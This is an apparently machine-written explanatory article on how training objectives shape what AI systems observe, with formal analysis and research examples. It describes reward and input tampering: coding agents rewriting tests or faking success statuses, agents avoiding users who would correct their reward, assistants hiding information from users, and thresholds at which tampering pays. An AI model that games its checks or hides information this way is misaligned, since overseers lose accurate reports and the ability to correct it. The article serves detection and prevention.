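# How an AI system's training objective can shape what it observes, and how to detect and limit this

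## What it means for an objective to shape what a system observes

An observation channel is any route by which information about the world reaches an AI system, such as a camera, a search tool, a memory summary, a test result or a stream of user data. The outputs of many systems now help determine what information reaches them next, and training adjusts those outputs. Training can therefore change what these systems observe as well as how they respond to it, which it could not do if their channels were fixed, like the thermometer in a thermostat.

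A robot that aims its own camera is the clearest example of a system that shapes what it observes. An assistant with long-term memory writes notes about a conversation and later reads the notes instead of the conversation. A recommender shows people videos that change their tastes, and their later clicks become its new data.

The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as a reward or a prediction error. Co-adaptation here means the joint change that occurs when one objective trains both an observation channel and the behaviour that relies on it. "Co-adaptation of observation channels with the objective" is not an established technical term. The relevant evidence comes from robotics, computational neuroscience and the theory of reinforcement learning, and each field has its own vocabulary for it.

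### Basic concepts

A *reward* is a number that scores what a system has just done, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the system has observed so far into its next action, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. *Partial observability* means the observations leave some of the world's state hidden, so two different situations can look identical. If a system controls where its camera points, its actions also determine which parts of the state stay hidden.

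*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For a world state S and an observation O, it is I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O), the uncertainty about the state before the observation minus the uncertainty that remains after it. If a part is equally likely to be in any of four bins, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. A report that correctly identifies the bin carries 2 bits, and one that correctly identifies only whether the bin is in the left or right pair carries 1 bit. A report that always reads "bin one" carries 0 bits.

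### The loop

Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, built a robot arm with a mechanical eyeball that swivels to look around. People steered the arm through each task by remote control while a 360° camera recorded the scene. The researchers could use that recording to render what the eyeball would have seen in any direction, which let them train the robot's gaze even though the demonstrations included no eye movements.

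Training then runs in a loop. The eye's policy picks a direction, the simulator renders the view, and the hand's policy uses that view to predict the next stretch of arm movement. The closer this prediction is to the path the human operator took, the higher the eye's reward. The hand learns to imitate the operator from whatever views the eye supplies. The two policies have different loss functions, but both measure the mismatch between the predicted movement and the demonstration. Although training never specified where to look, the eye learned to sweep the room for a towel and then, once the arm had grasped it, to switch to the bucket where the towel belonged. In trials where neither object was in view at the start, the robot succeeded 60% of the time.

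More generally, a system makes an observation choice, an action whose purpose is to determine what it sees next. The choice changes the input, and the system responds to that input and receives a score. Training then credits both the observation choice and the response. Nothing in this process checks whether the view represented the room accurately, so a misleading view that led to a high score would receive the same credit as an accurate one.

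### Why the gradient contains no term for fidelity

The point is easier to see in symbols. Let φ stand for the parameters of the channel (where to point, what to write down) and θ for the parameters of the response. At step t the channel makes an observation choice c given the history h, the world returns an observation o, and the response policy picks an action a. The return depends on both sets of parameters:

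J(θ, φ) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state of the world, r the reward, and E the average over episodes. Training moves each set of parameters in the direction that raises J. The standard policy-gradient identity gives those directions as

∂J/∂φ = E[ Σₜ ∂ log κ(cₜ | hₜ; φ)/∂φ · Gₜ ]

∂J/∂θ = E[ Σₜ ∂ log π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ; θ)/∂θ · Gₜ ]

where κ is the probability of the observation choice, π the probability of the action, and Gₜ the reward collected from step t onwards. The same Gₜ multiplies both lines. After an episode that scored well, training makes the looks more likely and the moves more likely, and it has no other information about either. A designer who wanted fidelity for its own sake would have to add something to J, for instance λ·I(S; O), and only then would a term λ·∂I/∂φ appear in the channel's gradient. Without it, accuracy affects the channel's training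 only as far as accuracy changes G.

This also applies to systems without cameras. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a single return of this kind for an assistant whose actions include adding, updating, deleting and retrieving its own notes.

In some formulations information does appear in the objective, but as a cost. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, treat perception and action as two channels in series, from world state ω to percept x to action a, and choose both to maximise

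E[U(ω, a)] − (1/β₁)·I(Ω; X) − (1/β₂)·I(X; A)

The utility U depends only on the world and the action, so the percept adds no utility by itself. The two remaining terms penalize every bit of information that passes through, as a model of limited processing capacity. The test case is an imaginary animal that meets other animals of different sizes. Each small animal requires its own hunting technique, a generic technique works for all the medium ones, and the right response to any large one is to flee. Distinguishing one large predator from another would use bits without increasing utility, so the best perceptual channel groups them together.

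A still smaller example shows how the two halves pull on each other. Suppose a robot must fetch a part that is equally likely to lie on the left or the right shelf, for a reward of 1 if it reaches to the correct side and 0 otherwise. The camera faces the shelves with probability φ and the door with probability 1 − φ. When it faces the shelves, the arm reaches to the side where the part appears with probability θ. When it faces the door, the arm guesses. Then

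J = φθ + (1 − φ)/2,  ∂J/∂φ = θ − ½,  ∂J/∂θ = φ

How training moves the camera depends entirely on how the arm currently uses the picture. If the arm is poorly initialised, at θ = 0.4, the channel's gradient is −0.1, and training turns the camera away from the only useful sight in the room, even though the picture is perfectly accurate. Meanwhile, the arm improves. If both start from φ = 0.5 and learn at similar speeds, θ soon passes ½ and the camera turns back. But if the arm learns more than 25 times slower than the camera, φ reaches zero first, the arm's gradient vanishes, and the pair settles at a score of ½, with the camera facing the door and the arm guessing. Relative learning speed also matters in real implementations. Peng and colleagues report that convergence in their animal example depended crucially on separate learning rates, 0.006 for perception and 0.014 for action.

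Even when training reaches the good outcome, φ = θ = 1, the camera never faces the door. J does not penalize this, since the return is perfect and neither derivative depends on whether a person is standing at the door.

### Eye movements: joint learning that usually works

Co-adaptation is not in itself a fault. The clearest benign case is a family of models, called active efficient coding, of how infants learn to use two eyes together. In these models, a visual system learns an efficient code for what it sees while learning to move the eyes so that what it sees is easy to code. Zhang, Triesch and Shi (2016), in *An active efficient coding model of optokinetic nystagmus*, observe that perception and behaviour mostly develop robustly and in tandem, even though their dependence on each other looks fragile. Their own model is only partly a case of one objective training everything, since it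 learns by reinforcement to converge the eyes but relies on a separate learning rule and a hardwired reflex to follow moving scenes.

*The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions* (Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the purer version. A simulated agent looks at a textured surface between half a metre and six metres away. An encoder tries to reconstruct small patches of the two eyes' images from a limited stock of patterns. The reconstruction error trains the encoder, and its negative is the reward for the eye movements. When both eyes point at the same spot, the two images are nearly identical and so easier to encode, which means the movements that lower the error also fixate the object. After training, the eyes missed the correct angle by 0.12° on average, less than the width of one of the model's pixels, and by 0.21° on random-dot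 patterns of a type not used in training.

The objective did not have to reward accuracy directly because, in that environment, accuracy coincided with a low error. In the same work, this coincidence disappeared when the researchers turned one eye inward by 10° or heavily blurred one eye's input, because the two images no longer matched at any angle. The reward became flat, so it no longer favoured aligning the eyes, and the agent never learned to do so.

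A shared objective can also have a trivial solution that defeats its purpose. In 2020 Eckmann, Klimmasch and colleagues, in *Active efficient coding explains the development of binocular vision*, pointed out that an agent that only minimises lost information, H(R | C) for a retinal image R and its code C, could succeed by closing its eyes, because an empty image contains no information to lose. Neuroscientists call this the dark room problem. Klimmasch's agent avoided it because it could only turn its eyes inward or outward, and a background picture ensured that there was always something to encode. Eckmann and colleagues instead changed the objective to maximise the full mutual information, H(R) − H(R | C), with a separate reward for keeping the image rich, which is the kind of term that a plain return lacks.

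In *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, Bliek (2013) trained a network to predict the next view of a simulated camera. The camera saw a 32-by-32-pixel patch of a larger picture and could stay still or move one pixel in any of four directions. When the controller favoured whichever recent command had given the lowest prediction error, the camera mostly stood still. This strategy had the lowest error of the four compared, but it explored very little.

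The richer objective did not remove every bad equilibrium either. When Eckmann and colleagues put a simulated lens in front of one eye so that it could not focus on near objects, the encoder came to rely on the other eye, the model suppressed the blurred eye's central vision, and each change reinforced the other. The result resembled amblyopia (lazy eye). Removing the lens later restored normal vision only if the encoder could still learn. With the encoder frozen, the eyes stayed misaligned. This is probably the most practical finding in this literature for anyone repairing a trained system, because fixing a sensor may not fix a response the system learned while the sensor was faulty.

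### Four outcomes

Four things can happen to a channel under a shared objective, and they need separate names because a test for one will often miss the others.

The channel drops facts that the task does not need, such as the identity of a large predator or the person at the door. This is often the whole reason for training a channel. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the swivelling eyeball, redirects the view within a fixed stereo camera. This raised success on real tasks by about 40 percentage points over the same images without gaze. With colourful clutter on the table, it made the correct first grasp in 23 of 25 tape-handling trials, compared with 14 for a conventional set-up with cameras on the wrists. The loss of facts, most extreme in Bliek's motionless camera, matters when somebody later uses the channel to answer a question it was not trained for.

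Content is *detached* when the channel still delivers it, but it either no longer affects what the system does or is no longer grounded, meaning supported by what was actually observed. The first EyeRobot sometimes glanced left, saw no towel, and grasped at an average position on the right. Kerr and colleagues call this "blind grasping" and attribute it to the scarcity of demonstrations at the edges of the workspace. EyeRobot's successor sometimes rested its gaze on a pencil pouch that had always sat roughly straight ahead during data collection, apparently as a fixed point of reference. A person reading the gaze record could easily mistake the pouch for evidence the robot was using. *ActGaze* (2026), which also concerns robot manipulation, makes the underlying point that learning to predict actions does not by itself specify which parts of an image are relevant to them. Memory notes can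 also become detached when repeated summarising gradually distorts a fact.

The formulas so far compute reward from the state of the world, but real systems compute it from a measurement. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) separates the two. The true reward in state s is u(s), and the system receives d(u(s)), where d is whatever the sensor does to the signal. If the sensor is accurate, d changes nothing. The paper gives the example of a chess program that scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently capable program could set its sensor to report 1 permanently, and an agent that maximises the number it receives would prefer that to playing well. An agent that maximised u(s) directly would have no such reason to alter its sensor, but someone would first have to specify u.

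A system can change the world its sensor measures while the sensor stays accurate. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, and so soils clean ones to wash them again. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, s has changed but d has not. Every reading is true, so inspecting the sensor would reveal nothing wrong. A recommender whose users become easier to predict could fit the same description, even if no single recommendation looked out of place.

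## Finding the channels a system can influence and what it gains by altering them

Before training a system, a designer can learn a good deal about which of these outcomes threaten it. The designer lists every channel, asks three questions about each, and draws the routes by which the system's actions could affect its score.

### Listing the channels

One example is a coding agent, a language model that repairs bugs in a software repository. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. Each training environment supplies a past snapshot of the repository, a description of the bug, and hidden tests that fail on the snapshot and pass after a fix. The agent edits the files, the hidden tests run on what it leaves, and their result is the reward. Suppose this agent can also run some visible tests, read their output, and write notes that it rereads later in the task.

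The list should include channels that nobody meant to build. For example, if the people who prepared the environment forgot to trim the repository's version history, it may still contain the real fix, written after the snapshot date, and the agent can look it up.

For each channel, the designer then asks three questions.

*Can the system write to the channel?* It can if it has any way to change what the channel will report, such as editing a file, wording a note, turning a camera or changing a user's mind. Checking file permissions is enough only in the simplest cases. For example, a read-only test log may still contain whatever the agent's own program prints.

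In the formulas given earlier, an observation choice gets credit through the reward G that follows it. If G stops at the end of an episode and the agent reads its notes only in the next one, the gradient gives the note-writing no credit for its later effects. Other forms of selection can still favour such effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. That copying step can directly favour parameters that shift a learner's own inputs. A team that trains ten versions of a system and ships the top scorer is selecting in much the same way.

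*Does the score depend on the channel?* It can do so directly, or only through what the agent does next. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) isolates direct dependence. Two small language models answered questions and then graded their own answers. In one condition this grade was the reward. In another the models still graded themselves, but an external measure set the reward. On a summarisation task, the models' grades exceeded their true accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So the incentive explains perhaps 0.37 points of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence, which an analysis of incentives would not have found.

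For the coding agent the answers look roughly like this:

| Channel | Can the agent write to it? | Does credit reach the writes? | Does the score depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug description | No | No writes to credit | Only through the agent's actions |
| Source files | Yes, this is the job | Yes | Yes, the hidden tests run them |
| Visible tests and their output | Yes | Yes | Only if the scorer reuses those files |
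| Version history | It mainly reads it | Yes, for the choice to read | Only through the agent's actions |
| Notes | Yes | Yes, within an episode | Only through later actions, unless a grader reads them |
| Exit status of the test run | Yes, through code that runs during the test | Yes | Yes, if the scorer trusts it |

The exit status is the number a program returns to report success or failure. *Coding or Cheating?* lists exiting early with a success status among the known ways to cheat, along with modifying or deleting tests and writing code that handles only the test inputs. The source files also get three yeses, but an agent that edits them is doing what the designer wants. The table cannot separate these two cases because it does not record whether a change affects the score by making the program work.

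### Drawing the routes to the score

A causal influence diagram does record this. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) have three types of node: squares for decisions, diamonds for the score or utility, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one variable may causally affect another. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a variable that changes over time appears once per time step.

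Suppose that the scorer does reuse test files which the agent can edit. The main routes from action to reward are then:

- action → program → test result → reward
- action → test file → test result → reward
- action → notes → later action → program → test result → reward

The system can also get the same reward by altering the test file, without changing the program. The pattern to look for is an action that leads to reward by altering a channel, without producing the intended result.

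An incentive to control a channel exists when the system can score higher by changing what the channel reports. Everitt and colleagues make this precise as an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X. Take the system's best policy, with score U. Now let X alone take the value it would have had under some other decision d, leave all the other effects of the decision as they were, and call the resulting score U(X_d). The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

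E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. A diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce it. For example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to control the opinions. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the recommender's decision, so the diagram does not admit an incentive to control them.

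Suppose the coding agent can either try to fix the bug, which produces a correct program 60% of the time and leaves the test file alone, or leave the program broken and overwrite the test so that it always passes. A pass scores 1, so overwriting is optimal and U = 1. If we restore only the test file to the state it would have had under the honest option, the broken program fails the intact test and the score drops to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the test file. If we instead change only the program to the state it would have had under the honest option, the overwritten test still passes and the score stays at 1, so the agent has no incentive to control the program. The diagram allowed both incentives, but with these numbers, an agent that can reliably alter the test gains nothing by making the program work.

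According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), if every path from a channel to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence that channel is to make it more informative about something else. An optimal agent would therefore gain nothing by falsifying notes that only it reads. This no longer holds if a grader reads the notes and awards points for careful working, because the diagram then has an arrow from notes to reward. The rule also covers only optimal behaviour. In the earlier shelf example, the robot's camera fed only the arm, but it still turned to face the door because the arm had not yet learned to use the picture.

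A search for paths that bypass a working program will miss the leaked version history, because its path runs from the choice to read the history, through the program, to the tests. If the designer wanted the agent to learn to work out fixes, the diagram needs a separate node for "the agent worked out the fix", and the path through the history then goes around that node. Using these diagrams well probably depends mostly on writing down the intended result honestly.

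Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not compare the strength of two incentives, handles causal relationships that change over time poorly, and requires the person drawing the diagram to already know which variables affect which. Missing arrows are a more serious error than extra ones, because they can lead the analyst to rule out a channel that the agent can exploit, while extra arrows lead only to unnecessary checks. An open-source Python implementation can analyze diagrams too large to check by eye.

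### Changing the scoring rule or changing what it sees

Everitt and Hutter's earlier chess example used a single distortion, d, for anything that corrupted the reward. The later work on reward tampering divides this in two. In simplified form, the score at time t is

O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t),  R_t = R(O_t; Θᴿ_t)

where S is the state of the world, O is the observation given to the reward function, and R is the reward. The parameters Θᴼ describe how the observation depends on the state, and Θᴿ are the settings of the scoring rule. Reward function tampering changes Θᴿ or interferes with the process that is supposed to correct it. Tampering with the inputs changes Θᴼ, so an intact rule scores false information.

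Everitt and colleagues illustrate both in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. To model function tampering, they put the two reward settings on the floor as tiles, each of which flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and a visit to the user corrects them. An optimal reward-maximising agent avoids the user, sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 at each step, while the intended rule would give it 0. Even avoiding the user counts as tampering here, because the designers assumed that the user would get a chance to correct the settings.

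In the other version, the rule is correct and counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and one tile lets it add a fake diamond to that view. It scores highest by adding four fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. In a more everyday example, also hypothetical, Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

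The distinction matters in practice for coding agents. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One file held the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other, the test file, held the code that checked the answer. A model could cheat by rewriting the check, which is tampering with the function, or by changing the target to one it could reach, which is tampering with the input. One 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model, trained differently, cheated only by altering the puzzle. A monitor that watched only the test file would have missed all of the smaller model's cheats.

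Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs is neither sort of tampering, because it leaves the rule and its inputs intact. It exploits a rule that poorly measures what the designer wanted. Some changes in the relation between the world and the observation are not tampering either. A robot that turns its head changes what it sees, and usually should. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to conditions or a range of variation that the designer intended, so someone has to state them. For the coding agent, a condition might be that it may add tests but not alter existing ones, although some bug fixes require changing a test that was wrong.

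The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent and the scorer share a channel. An agent that relies on the test output to find bugs loses useful information when it corrupts that output. If the scorer reads a separate copy, the agent can corrupt the copy and still read the accurate output itself, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

### How sure an agent must be before tampering pays

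*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) derives a bound, for idealised agents, on how likely tampering must be to succeed before it is worth trying, which a diagram does not show. The paper imagines a device, the *delusion box*, between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation the environment returns, and the agent receives the output. The program initially leaves every observation unchanged. But the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum.

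Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward for honest work when it does. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument as two bounds:

value of using the box ≥ P · 1

value of not using it ≤ P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

The box is certainly the better choice once the lower bound in the first line exceeds the upper bound in the second. Rearranging gives

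P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The threshold falls to 0.56 if honest work yields 0.2 and rises to 0.95 if honest work yields 0.95, but it never drops below one half.

These figures are not a safety margin, because an agent that can test a suspected loophole at little loss of reward needs very little confidence that it exists to make the test worthwhile. Both bounds rest on assumptions that count against trying the box. The first assumes that the agent gets nothing if it tries a box that does not exist, and the second assumes that honest work would earn a perfect score in that case. Suppose instead that an episode has 100 steps, that honest work earns 0.7 per step whether or not the box exists, and that the agent can find out whether it exists by wasting one step. Trying the box then has an expected reward of 100P + 69.3(1 − P), compared with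 70 for never trying it, so trying is better at any P above about 0.023.

Hibbard adds that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs, and that exploration can push P as close to 1 as one likes. Africa and Ting prove a related result for when P is already 1. If a tampering action that secures the maximum reward is always available, and honest actions average at most r at each step, then tampering now is better by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

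The agent's objective determines what happens to the rest of its perception. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent has to overwrite only the reward, and it still receives accurate information about everything else. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations has to fake the observations themselves. In their model, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If faking success takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes five, using the box is better once P exceeds 2³⁻⁵, or 25%. An agent that maximises correct predictions programs the box to output something predictable, and so stops receiving any information about its environment. Bliek's camera did a milder version of this when it kept its prediction error low by standing still.

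Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that seeks knowledge, and argue that it would not consistently use the box, since it learns nothing from output it wrote itself. They recommend this design, but in the simulations in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), one version of it, which seeks unpredictable observations, stopped in front of a source of random noise and no longer explored. Another version, which seeks information gain, explored normally.

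### When the altered channel belongs to the overseer

Besides the channels that feed itself or its scorer, an agent may also alter what a human sees, and this needs its own row in the inventory. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study the most favourable case, an assistant that has exactly the same reward as the person it helps, though only the person knows what that reward is. The assistant has no reward signal to corrupt. They call an action *observation-interfering* if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. They find three reasons why such an assistant might still interfere.

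An assistant may hide information from a user because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant can only hide entries, its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones, so that the user picks a version that works. It no longer has this reason to hide entries if it can tell the user which versions are compatible, or if it has no private information. In another example, the assistant has no private information and can choose whether to turn on logging before it attempts an installation that succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user does best not to run it, and gets 0. With a log,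 the user runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant's best policy is therefore to turn on logging, even though the log will show when its installation failed.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics processors, watches which one the user picks, and uses what it learns when it later has to choose for the user. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can state the preference directly or adopts a strategy that conveys it.

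Finally, people make mistakes, and a shorter message can reduce them. Emmons and colleagues model a user who chooses the better of two options more reliably when the difference between them is large. In their example, one command-line flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which flag is better, so the user compares an average value of 4 with 0. At the example's level of rationality, the user gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is tiny, but they prove that for any finite level of rationality in this model, there is some situation in which every optimal policy interferes.

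If a user knows that the assistant always hides exactly the incompatible package versions, they can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always some optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even where individual actions do, but the human's strategy in that pair may be quite unnatural. In the cluster example, if the user instead just picks the better-looking computer, the optimal assistant has to interfere at the level of the whole policy too.

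Evidence that an assistant withheld something from its user shows an auditor that the user's view is no longer an independent check on the assistant, whatever the motive. That evidence alone is not enough to conclude that the assistant's objective conflicts with the user's.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

An incentive in a diagram does not show that training will produce the incentivised behaviour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work on reward tampering. A path means only that one variable can depend on another, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but cannot establish one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

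In one of Aslanides' simulations, an agent in a grid could earn ordinary rewards from a dispenser or step on a tile that replaced every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six steps ahead, so it searched for the dispenser normally until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to the tile. The diagram for this environment is the same at every moment, so it could not be used to predict when the behaviour would change.

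Most language models learn by trial and error, and training can reinforce only what a model tries, so whether it discovers tampering depends partly on chance. If a model tampers in one attempt out of 100,000 on average, the chance that it tampers at least once in a training run of 256,000 attempts is about 92%. If it tampers in one attempt out of ten million, the chance is about 2.5%.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on their puzzle, and only two learned to cheat. The others improved at the actual task. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They kept every example that passed the test, including about 1.2% that had passed by cheating. Two models that had not learned to cheat before now reached cheating rates of 80 to 90% during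 reinforcement learning, although one model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four models learned to cheat once a prompt or earlier training documents had described how. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several rounds before they found an exploit, and then almost always used it again.

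So the objection is right about any single run, but a system that has not tampered may simply not have found the method yet, and a few bad examples in its training data can supply it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when cheating took hold in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheated. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. It also varied between runs of the same training recipe. From ten runs of a small model, their simulator predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of about 11%.

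That method requires a detector for the cheating in question and some runs in which the cheating has already appeared. For a loophole nobody has seen used, the inventory and the diagram may be the only tools available. In that case, a short pilot run with no tampering is weak grounds for removing a channel from the list, particularly if the full run will be longer, sample more attempts per problem, or start from a model fine-tuned on data that nobody checked for cheating.

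## Predicting which facts a trained channel keeps and which it drops

Even without tampering, a channel can omit a fact that someone needs later. Developers can often predict these omissions before training, because they depend mainly on whether a fact ever changes the right response and how many resources it takes to carry.

### A channel with fewer bits can score higher

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a world small enough to check every case. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the first bit. A representation sorts the states into categories, and the agent must answer from the category alone.

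One representation has two categories, {00, 01} and {10, 11}. It carries 1 bit of information about the state, and an agent using it can always name the first bit correctly. Another has three categories, {00, 10}, {01} and {11}. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which gives 2 bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which gives 1, so it carries 1.5 bits on average. But 00 and 10 share a category and require different answers, so the agent must get one of them wrong, and its best possible score is 75%.

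Suppose an auditor wants to know the second bit. With the first representation, the best possible score is 50%, and later processing cannot improve it because 00 and 01 look identical by the time they reach the agent. With the three-category representation, an agent could answer perfectly. The first representation's perfect training score did not reveal that it would be useless for the auditor's question.

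A system can also fail a new question because its answering rule was fitted to a different task, even though its channel kept the needed fact. This is easier to fix. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues took a representation that distinguishes all four states, found the best answering rule for one task, and applied that rule unchanged to another. The rule fell short in all six combinations they tried, although the representation contained everything needed. An auditor can check whether the channel kept a fact by training a new readout, a small model that predicts the fact from the channel's output alone. If the readout succeeds, the channel still carries the fact and the system isn't using it. If several good readouts do no better than chance, the fact is probably gone.

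### What a price on information changes

When using more information carries no penalty, making a representation finer never lowers its best attainable score. If we split the category {10, 11} into {10} and {11}, an agent can give both new categories the old one's answer and score as well as before. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 cases in which one representation refines another, across three tasks: naming the first bit, naming the second, and saying whether the two differ. The finer representation had the higher best score in 90 cases and tied in 45. The two-category representation beat the three-category one because it kept a different distinction, not because discarding information was itself an advantage.

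The ties are where facts get lost. On the first-bit task, a representation that distinguishes all four states scores 100%, and so does the one with two categories. Nothing in the score favours keeping the second bit, so even a tiny cost is enough to remove it. If V is the score, C the number of bits carried and λ the price per bit, the net result is

J = V − λC

and the two-category representation wins at any price above zero. A high enough price also removes useful information. A representation that only separates state 11 from the other three carries about 0.81 bits and raises the best score from 50% to 75%. That is worth paying for only if a bit costs less than about 0.31.

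The same formula shows how often a fact has to matter for the channel to keep it. Suppose a fraction q of training episodes ask for the second bit, the rest ask for the first, and the agent knows which question it faces. Keeping the second bit lets the agent always answer correctly in those episodes instead of guessing right half the time. This raises the average score by q/2 but uses one more bit, so the best channel keeps the second bit only if the penalty per bit, λ, is less than q/2. If 1% of episodes ask for the second bit, a penalty of just over 0.005 per bit is enough to remove it.

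Few developers explicitly penalize a channel for the information it keeps, although Peng and colleagues' animal model includes such penalties. A narrow network layer, a low-resolution camera or a length limit on an assistant's notes has a similar effect, because keeping one fact then means dropping another.

### Does selection favour accurate perception?

Perception researchers have debated a version of this question for years, with natural selection in place of training and fitness in place of the objective. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) simulated agents that compete for territories. The basic game has three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. The "truth" agent sees the exact amounts, while the "simple" agent sees only green for amounts above a threshold and red for the rest. Because seeing more takes time and energy, the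 simple agent chooses first, and each agent loses fitness for every bit it uses, about 20 bits for truth and 3 for simple. The simple strategy drove truth to extinction for most thresholds. Even when the threshold was badly placed, truth won only if the loss per bit was small.

A simple agent that chooses first and uses its best threshold, about 58, gets an average of 69.7 units of food. The best of the three territories holds 75.5 on average, and a random one holds 50.5. Three bits therefore provide about 77% of the improvement over random choice that seeing everything would provide. Even for an agent with no rival, the other 17 bits are not worth collecting if each uses up more than about 0.34 units of food.

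This part of the work is consistent with the four-state example. When Mark and colleagues removed the payoff penalty for information and gave the agent an increasing number of evenly spaced categories, its payoff rose until there were about ten boundaries, then stayed level.

The simple agent's perception is still partly accurate, because green always means more food than red. To remove this remaining accuracy, Mark and colleagues made middling quantities the most valuable, just as a little water may be worth more to a thirsty mouse than a lake. An agent can then do well by using one percept for "too little or too much" and another for "about right". They report that agents using such strategies can drive out agents whose percepts preserve the order of the quantities. They call these *interface strategies*, by analogy with a computer desktop, whose icons are useful although they look nothing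 like the hardware.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), formalises the argument as a theorem. It compares a strategy that first estimates the true state of the world with one that only maximises expected payoff. It shows that the payoff-maximising strategy does consistently better, by a margin that grows with the number of possible percepts.

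The result depends heavily on how the theorem defines the truth strategy, which treats the most likely state as certain. Suppose a pool has a 60% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of being poisonous, and drinking has a payoff of 10 if it is safe and −50 if it is poisonous. The truth strategy treats the pool as safe and drinks, for an expected payoff of −14. The payoff-maximising strategy refuses and gets 0. The truth strategy does worse because it ignores the 40% chance of poison. An agent with accurate probabilities for every state could calculate the expected payoff and would also refuse. The theorem is therefore a good argument against committing to a best guess too early, but a much weaker one against accurate perception.

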